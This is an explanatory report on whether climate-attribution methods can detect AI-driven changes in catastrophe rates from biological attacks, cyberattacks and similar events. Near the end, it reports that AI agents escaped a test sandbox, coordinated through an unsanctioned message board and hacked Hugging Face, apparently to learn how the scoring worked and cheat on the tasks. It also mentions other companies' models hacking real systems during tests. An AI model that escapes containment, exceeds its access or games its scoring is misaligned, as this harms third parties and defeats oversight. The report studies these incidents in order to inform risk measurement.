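
### Background rates without a control run

Climate modellers can estimate noise by simulating centuries without human forcing. Nobody can rerun recent history with AI removed, so the estimate has to come from records of epidemics, cyberattacks and wars, all of which were changing before AI became widespread.

Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that people who work on the risk often use a chemical attack as an example instead, the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo by the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people. Accidents are hard to count too. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, so even the number of recent large epidemics caused by humans is uncertain.

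Estimates of the natural background also depend partly on judgement. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports on a tournament that included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Their median estimate of catastrophic risk from natural pathogens was 1 per cent, close to the median of 0.85 per cent among experts on biological risk, though both groups could be wrong. The experts generally gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for the other biological risks.

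Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but the counts are unreliable. Murray and colleagues note that attackers usually reveal only their successes, while victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation and can't report one they never noticed. If there are 1,000 attacks every year but the share that victims report rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the recorded number rises from 400 to 600. Poisson noise for a count of 400 is only about 20, so this false increase would be overwhelmingly significant in a statistical test. Better AI tools for spotting intrusions could produce such an increase.

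There are also fewer independent events than there appear to be. One phishing campaign can send emails to thousands of people, so counting each email as a separate attack would be like treating neighbouring rain gauges as independent. The record of wars is much longer, but weapons and alliances have changed so much that the frequency of wars in the 19th century is a doubtful guide to the present.

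There is no period for any of these events in which AI changed and everything else stayed the same. Cheaper DNA synthesis made genetic engineering easier while AI was improving, and cryptocurrency made ransoms easier to collect. Both changes would distort the estimated effect of AI, as growing cities would in a regression on global temperature.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomized trial can create a real counterfactual on a small scale. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described studies of AI-related biological risk as nascent and often speculative. The evidence has since improved. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models without the usual safety filters, from Anthropic,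 Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

The tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus not known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five without AI (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

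The trial therefore did not detect any uplift (how much more people can do with AI help than without it), but AI could still have doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but there were so few successes that they estimated the trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds at only 36 per cent. A non-significant result would occur about 64 per cent of the time if AI had doubled the odds and at least 95 per cent of the time if it had no effect, so the lack of significance alone favours no effect by only about 1.5 to 1.

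Smaller successes provided more information, much as moderate rain provides more data than floods. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more of the AI group reached every step except completing the DNA assembly. That exception suggests that progress through early steps may not lead to final success. A model that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

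Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. The contrast with Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that hands-on skill was an obstacle in the laboratory. However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's conversations and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so a repeat of the trial could have a different result, though better advice would not necessarily lead to more completed work.

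Evidence on hacking is thinner. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used AI to attempt exercises from a national competition. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the student's progress was due to AI.

Even a perfect trial of novices would leave most of the path to a catastrophe unexamined. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the steps separately instead of as one project. A real attack would also require someone who wants to cause an epidemic, avoids the police and releases something that spreads.

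### Estimating the rest of the chain

Researchers have filled these gaps mainly by asking people for probabilities. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers attacks by individuals or very small groups. For each type of person, such as biologists with doctorates, the yearly probability of an epidemic is approximately

P ≈ A × L × (1 − O) × R × E

A is the number of such people, L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, O is the share who would be caught or stopped, R is the share who would try in a given year, and E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. A sixth parameter is the number of deaths.

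Righetti estimates that the total probability is 0.15 per cent a year, and that it would rise to 1.0 per cent if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers plan. The number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise about 11-fold, but the risk would rise only about sevenfold, because most of the added people are less likely to try than specialists. The share who would try matters as much as laboratory skill, since doubling either doubles the result, but no trial can measure that share. Righetti puts it at about 0.03 per million graduates a year without AI and 0.06 with it.

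*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters directly about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before Hong and colleagues' results were known, and 65 of them again afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both surveys. The table gives median estimates of yearly risk, except where the estimate is Righetti's own.

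| Source | Assumed change | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | AI matches a top team on a virology test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Williams and colleagues | The same, with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues | A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |
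| Righetti | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The medians don't show how much forecasters disagree. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Righetti's 90 per cent interval for the risk with AI is 0.15 to 13 per cent. The rows are also not independent, because Righetti helped write the 2025 survey and was a senior author of the laboratory trial.

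The surveys' figures also do not give a probability ratio in the climate sense. The 0.3 per cent is an overall forecast for 2028, so it already includes the effect of whatever AI the experts expected by then, and the risk in a world without AI might be lower. The rise to 1.5 per cent may also include more than the effect of AI matching the virologists, because someone who learns that it has done so might conclude that AI is progressing faster in general. Righetti's model is closer to a counterfactual, because he changes only the inputs he thinks AI would affect.

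Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5 per cent, but the median in the later survey was still 0.3 per cent. The two surveys had different samples, but a physical relation between a forcing and a response would not depend on who was surveyed.

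The forecasters could check one of their predictions, that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. Only about 5 per cent did. On learning this, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. That is a reasonable response to a small trial of one step towards an epidemic, but the trial tested the forecasters' views about laboratory skill, not about how many people would attack.

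### Models of cyber risk

Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each, expected yearly harm is the product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They first estimated the factors for a world in which AI gave attackers negligible help. They then re-estimated them for attackers who had the best AI of 2025 and for attackers whose AI could complete every task in the chosen benchmarks. With the AI of 2025, expected harm was higher in seven of the nine scenarios.

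These estimates resemble the paired simulations of event attribution, but they rest on opinion instead of physics. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model to answer as five imaginary experts. In the ransomware scenario, which the model also assessed, the human experts estimated much larger increases in risk, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The estimated decreases in risk in two scenarios may be partly artificial, because the language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so cut off some of the largest losses. Because the four factors are multiplied together, overestimating each by half makes the product about five times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

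Their models are even less informative about catastrophes than about ordinary crime. They estimate average harm and do not model the tail separately, although the damage from a successful attack probably has a heavy tail. They also assume that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders do not respond. If AI enables a kind of attack that nobody attempted before, the baseline is zero and the ratio is infinite. As with heat above a fitted upper bound, an infinite ratio does not measure how likely the event has become.

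### What would mark AI's part

If AI changed the pattern of attacks distinctively, investigators might recognize its effect before the total clearly rose. Murray and colleagues distinguish between more attacks, more successful attacks and attacks on larger or better-defended targets. Together, these three changes could serve as a fingerprint, though Murray and colleagues do not use that term. In their ransomware scenarios, for example, successful attacks increase much more against small firms than against large ones. But the nine scenarios do not share a pattern. AI does not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, and no single factor explains most of the increase.

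Other causes can also produce much the same pattern. Suppose AI raises ransomware attacks on small firms by 40 per cent and on large ones by 10 per cent, while gangs that rent out ready-made ransomware raise them by 30 and 10 per cent. These numbers are invented. If both counts have equal, independent noise, the similarity of the two patterns is

r² = (40 × 30 + 10 × 10)²/[(40² + 10²)(30² + 10²)] ≈ 0.994

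Separating the two causes multiplies the width of the confidence interval for AI's scaling factor by √[1/(1 − r²)], or about 13. Suppose AI also makes attackers 50 per cent faster at exploiting newly published flaws, while rented ransomware does not. With speed as a third, equally noisy measurement, r² falls to 0.40 and the interval is only 1.3 times as wide as it would be without having to separate the causes. Measuring one feature that AI changes and other causes don't therefore helps more than measuring many features that they all change.

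It is hard to be sure that any feature is unique to AI. Ordinary software can also speed up attacks. An attack beyond the attacker's known skill might point to AI, but the attacker could have hired help or watched instructional videos. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Investigators also learn how skilled attackers are only when they identify them, so better policing could change the apparent pattern.

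Records from a single incident can be stronger evidence than a statistical pattern. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and The Irish Times reports that 700 agents worked together through an unsanctioned message board. Such records can establish that AI carried out an attack, but not how much AI has raised the rate of attacks. There is no comparable case for biological weapons. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a weapons project.

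Attackers can also try to remove the evidence, a problem that doesn't arise in climate attribution. A summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* warns that AI could design biological agents that existing methods can't trace. It also mentions a start-up, Radical Numerics, which says its model can recognize AI-engineered pathogens. If such detectors work, attackers will have a reason to design around them, so a fingerprint that identifies AI this year might not do so next year.

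### Where the analogy breaks down

People respond to the risk from AI by trying to reduce it. Developers vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, and *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the UK government is putting £100 million into a laboratory whose aims include preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Suppose AI triples the number of capable attackers, but new defences stop two-thirds of them. The record would show no change, even though removing the defences would triple the risk. A researcher therefore has to say whether the counterfactual world without AI also lacks the defences built because of AI. Flood barriers raise a similar problem for studies of flood damage, but not for studies of rainfall.

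The driver also changes within months. New models from OpenAI and Anthropic became available while Hong and colleagues' trial was still running, and the results appeared the following February. Climate scientists can spend decades measuring the response to a slowly rising forcing, but a trial of AI takes most of a year to run and publish, and by then people have started to replace the models it tested.

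No physical law connects AI capability to successful attacks, either. The link between temperature and water vapour is the same in any decade, so a relation measured in the past remains useful. The link between AI capability and attacks can change with what else attackers can use. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments that run them. People still had to set it up, prepare materials and deal with some equipment failures, and the work did not involve living cells. But if similar laboratories become widely available, a novice's lack of practical skill will matter less, and the same improvement in AI could raise the risk by more than it would have in 2025.

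## Testing each technique on one catastrophe rate

An invented example shows how much each climate technique could help in studying catastrophe risk from AI. Suppose catastrophes of some kind happen once every ten years on average, and AI doubles the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. A researcher knows the old rate exactly and knows when it changed. She tests for a rise at the 5 per cent level and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

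These assumptions are generous to her. In the surveys of biological risk, the median expert put the yearly probability of a large human-caused epidemic at about 0.3 per cent. If events were that rare, the waits for methods that count them would be about 33 times as long.

### Counting catastrophes

She needs about 90 years, according to the square-root formula for counts. While she waits, she should expect 18 catastrophes at the new rate, about nine more than at the old rate.

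The rate might also keep rising. If it doubled every ten years, a simple count would need only about 28 years to detect the increase. But by then catastrophes would be seven times as frequent as before, and about nine would have happened instead of the three expected at the original rate.

A decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the rate has not changed. The probability of such a decade is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, at the old rate and e⁻², or 14 per cent, at the doubled rate, so it favours no change over a doubling by a factor of only about 2.7. That should lower a 50 per cent probability of a doubling to 27 per cent, and an 80 per cent probability to 60 per cent. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds of a doubling by about 0.9 and each catastrophe multiplies them by 2, so one catastrophe offsets about seven quiet years.

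*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives three times the average gap between events as a rule of thumb for how long to wait before concluding that a rate has fallen. The rule follows from the same calculation as the 3/n limit for a record with no events. The wait would be 30 years in the invented case, and the book gives 300 years for wars on the scale of the two world wars.

Wars provide a real example of the problem. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Wars in the largest quarter, each with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. The rate had halved, but most of the histories he simulated with a constant risk of war contained a period at least as long and as quiet. He estimated that the lull would have to continue for about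 100 years after 2003 to become statistically significant.

The formula gives a wait of about 104 years to detect a fall of that size from a known rate, and 64 of those years had passed by 2003. Clauset's estimate of the wait is probably longer because he did not treat the old rate as known. He drew the sizes of his simulated wars from the whole record, including the quiet years.

*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) did find changes around 1910 and 1950, and also in the 1830s and 1994. It used methods designed for heavy-tailed data and looked for any change in the data's statistical properties, so it could find shifts that a count of large wars would miss. But it covered nearly two centuries of wars, and nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes involving AI.

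### Pooling kinds of catastrophe

Suppose there are ten kinds of catastrophe, each with a rate of 0.1 a year, and AI doubles them all. The total rises from one a year to two, and the researcher needs only about nine years if the kinds are independent. If their yearly counts have an average correlation of 0.3, the ten kinds provide only as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and she needs about 33 years. Some correlation is likely, because a single war or a flaw in one widely used model could lead to several kinds of catastrophe in the same year.

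Ten kinds of catastrophe at this rate would average one a year in total, so "catastrophe" would have to include fairly modest disasters. If each kind happened only once a century, the ten together would have the original rate of 0.1 a year, and pooling them would bring her back to 90 years.

Pooling also works badly if AI affects only some of the kinds. If it doubled the rates of two of the ten, the total would rise from 1.0 to 1.2 a year, and she would need about 170 years to detect the increase. If she knew in advance which two to watch, she could count only those and would need about 45 years.

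Watching those two kinds is a simple version of fingerprinting and requires a prediction in advance. The models of AI-assisted cyberattacks gave no consistent pattern, so for now researchers have little basis for choosing which two kinds to watch.

### Learning from smaller events

Suppose the probability that an event exceeds a given size is proportional to that size raised to the power −0.5. The tail exponent is then 0.5, and its inverse, the shape parameter, is 2, which means a far heavier tail than that of rainfall. Events at least one-hundredth as severe as a catastrophe are 100^0.5, or 10, times as frequent as catastrophes, so one happens every year on average. If AI doubles the frequency of events of every size, the researcher can detect the change in about nine years by counting these events.

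But AI could make events more severe without making them more frequent. Suppose the smaller events still happen once a year, but the tail exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The share that reach the size of a catastrophe rises from 100^(−0.5), or 10 per cent, to 100^(−0.35), or 20 per cent. Catastrophes become twice as frequent, but a count of the smaller events would show no change however long she waited.

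To detect this change, she has to measure how large the events are. She divides the size of each event by the minimum size she counts and takes the logarithm. The inverse of the average logarithm is an estimate of the exponent. After k events, the logarithm of that estimate has a standard error of about 1/√k, so the number of events she needs is

k = (z₁ + z₂)²/[ln(0.5/0.35)]² = 6.18/0.127 ≈ 49

At one event a year, that takes 49 years. Clauset's results suggest that the approximation is good. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated a tail exponent of 0.53 with an uncertainty of 0.07, and the approximation gives 0.53/√51, which is also 0.07.

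She could shorten the wait by including even smaller events. Events one-ten-thousandth as severe as a catastrophe would happen ten times a year at the old exponent. If their frequency stayed the same, a fall in the exponent to about 0.42 would double the rate of catastrophes. Detecting that fall would take about 230 events, or 23 years. But she would have to assume that one exponent describes events whose sizes differ by a factor of 10,000. Clauset did not assume this even for wars, and left the 44 smallest out of his fit.

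Small events are also much more likely than catastrophes to go unrecorded. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, with official records from California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report every collision within ten days. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, probably in part because the database also included crashes of Teslas under human supervision.

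One disclosure can also add more cases than all the other entries combined. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The count is two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase probably comes from three entries that each summarize many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

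A researcher can at least calculate how much incomplete reporting could distort her result. If people report between 30 and 60 per cent of small events in each period, the true change behind a recorded doubling could be anything from no increase to a fourfold one. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes a general method for calculating such bounds. To narrow the bounds, she needs to know more precisely what share of events people report, which she can't learn from more years of the same news reports.

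### Finding a driver with its own timing

A measured driver helps only if it rises and falls at different times from other possible causes. Suppose the researcher relates the number of catastrophes each year to a measure of AI use, while DNA synthesis, another possible cause, becomes cheaper. As with similar fingerprints, a correlation of r between the two trends multiplies the years of data she needs by about 1/(1 − r²). If she would otherwise need 90 years, she needs 120 at a correlation of 0.5 and more than 900 at 0.95.

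She would learn more from places where AI use changed for unrelated reasons. For example, one country might block a service for several years while its neighbours kept using it. If the harm fell only in that country and rose again when the service returned, cheaper DNA synthesis could not easily explain the pattern.

There may also be a cause that nobody has measured. *Quantifying Automation Risk* gives a formula for how strong it would have to be to explain an observed probability ratio R completely. The hidden cause would have to raise both AI use and the probability of harm by a factor of at least

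R + √[R(R − 1)]

For a doubling, this is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. The calculation does not rule out a hidden cause, because one that strong is possible when so many technologies are spreading together.

For self-driving cars, researchers can measure exposure directly, in miles driven. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2024 while the number per million miles fell. They attributed the incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous cars. Dividing by miles is the right approach, but chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong about 27 per cent of the time.

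Few other AI systems have such a good measure of exposure. News coverage can also create a false link between AI use and harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that people report more incidents when AI attracts more public attention, so use and recorded harm rise together even if the true rate of harm is constant. Coverage can also understate harm, because journalists may stop covering incidents once they become routine.

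### Near misses as an early signal

Cooling in the stratosphere was useful early evidence because it was physically linked to greenhouse gases. Engineers use near misses as similar evidence about nuclear accidents. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes a US programme that began in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The programme's analysts look for precursors, events that could have been steps towards severe damage to a reactor core.

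Analysts place each precursor on an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, and calculate the probability that the remaining safety systems would also have failed. From about 19,400 reports, they identified 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979 and estimated that severe core damage would occur 0.0023 times per reactor per year. For 1980 and 1981 they identified 58 precursors, nearly twice as many per year, but these were less dangerous. The estimated frequency of core damage fell to 0.00016 per reactor per year, about a fourteenth of the earlier estimate.

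Suppose that every invented catastrophe begins as a near miss, that there are 20 near misses a year, and that each has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a catastrophe. This gives the original rate of 0.1 catastrophes a year. If AI doubles the number of near misses, the researcher can detect the change in less than six months. But if AI doubles the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe, the number of near misses stays the same. She would then have to find out how well the remaining defences work, for example by testing them.

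Nuclear regulators have much better data than anyone has for AI. The law requires plants to report safety failures, and inspectors work at every site, so Sattison considers compliance almost complete. But he warns against using the programme's reports to work out the overall trend in risk, because analysts changed their models and their criteria for choosing precursors over the years.

An event tree can also omit the branch that leads to the accident. The National Academies' *Understanding Accident Precursors* explains that every earlier case of a relief valve sticking open was a precursor to Three Mile Island. Before the accident, few reactor engineers would have believed that operators could fail to recognize the problem. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) reports that data on precursors improve estimates of rare accidents, but it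 demonstrates its method on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, and precursors are much easier to recognize after an accident has happened.

### Simulating a world without AI

A model could estimate the rate of catastrophes with and without AI, but nobody has a tested model of this kind. Suppose the researcher multiplies four estimated effects of AI, much as in the models of cyberattacks, and gets a probability ratio of 2. If the 95 per cent interval for each effect extends from half to twice the estimate, and the errors are independent, the interval for the ratio extends from 0.5 to 8, so the result is consistent with AI having halved the risk or multiplied it by eight. The interval is wider if the errors tend to go in the same direction.

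Mengesha and colleagues suggest that researchers decline to give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. In one of the surveys of epidemic risk, the middle half of the forecasts alone spanned a factor of 200. By that standard, researchers should not yet give a single number for the risk, let alone for AI's effect on it.

Researchers could test such a model by using it to predict the frequency of common harms, such as ransomware attacks, before the data arrive. If it did this well for several years, they would have more reason to trust it about ordinary crime. To trust it about catastrophes, they would also need evidence that the largest attacks follow the same process as smaller ones.

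### Reconstructing a single incident

Storylines are easier to adapt to AI because software leaves detailed records and investigators can sometimes rerun it with one condition changed. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows the strengths and limits of this approach. It began when OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during internal tests of hacking ability.

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks were impossible, the models could work on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew the models away from their assigned goals. There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. No model had ever solved 22 per cent of the tasks, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved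 one to come up in their messages.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its baseline when they ran with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. This resembles a storyline because it compares behaviour on the same kind of task under different conditions. But OpenAI reported the result itself, and it changed the instructions and software together. It had also stopped running the model mainly responsible for the incident by 25 July, so the experiments may have used a different one.

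OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the tasks. Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that the agents could cheat on tasks that had no valid answer. They had about 1,300 transcripts but only six days at OpenAI, and could not run the main model. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, using one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. As these two accounts show, investigators can disagree about why an incident happened even when they have far more detailed records than exist for any storm.

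Neither account gives the rate of such incidents. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered, and the agreed questions left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. To estimate the rate, researchers would also need to know how many similar tests ended without an attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that a full investigation should also examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and that this could take weeks or months.

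Studying only the incidents that companies disclose introduces another bias. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Counting incidents by disclosure date would suggest a sudden increase, but the companies may just have started looking harder. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Staff had noticed suspicious activity in June and decided not to stop the test. Incidents at less prominent companies may never become public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

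Reconstruction could still help the researcher studying the invented catastrophes. If AI doubles the rate and prevents no catastrophes, half of those that happen would not have happened without AI. If investigators could reliably identify these, a single case would show that AI can cause a catastrophe. She would have an 80 per cent chance of seeing such a case within 16 years, whereas she needs 90 years to detect the change from counts.

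But the investigators would have to be very reliable. If they wrongly blamed AI for one in ten of the other catastrophes, the chance of at least one false attribution in 16 years would be about 15 per cent. Even a correct attribution would not show that the overall rate had risen, because AI might have prevented other catastrophes. Investigators would have no incident to study in those cases.

### Which techniques carry over

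| Technique | Does it carry over to AI? | What data would change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistical power and detection times | As it is | None, though better background rates would make the answers more accurate |
| Counting catastrophes | As it is, but far too slow for a doubling | Signs of a much larger increase, which would be quicker to detect |
| Pooling kinds of catastrophe | In altered form, with an allowance for shared causes | Long records showing that the kinds are nearly independent and that AI affects them all |
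| Fingerprints | In altered form, using features of how attacks happen | A pattern predicted in advance and confirmed in incidents with known causes |
| Smaller events | In altered form, measuring their sizes as well as their number | Complete records, and evidence that small and large events change together |
| A measured driver | In altered form, comparing places where AI use changed at different times | Evidence that other causes changed at the same times, which would rule it out |
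| Quiet early variables | In altered form, as reports of near misses | A tested estimate of how often near misses become catastrophes |
| A simulated counterfactual world | Not at all for catastrophe rates, though trials can test single steps | A model that repeatedly predicts common harms and has evidence linking them to catastrophes |
| Storylines | In altered form, as reconstructions of incidents | Data on all comparable tests, including uneventful ones, which would help give a rate |

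Better reporting would improve several of these techniques, but the existing laws are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act does not require the authorities to combine or publish these reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a few developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law requires public disclosure.

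The reports of security breaches and loss of control could be the most useful, because many of these incidents will be near misses. To estimate a rate from them, regulators would also need to know how much developers use and test their models. Regulators would have to keep the definition of an incident fixed, or reclassify old reports whenever they changed it. Otherwise, a change in the definition could look like a change in the risk.
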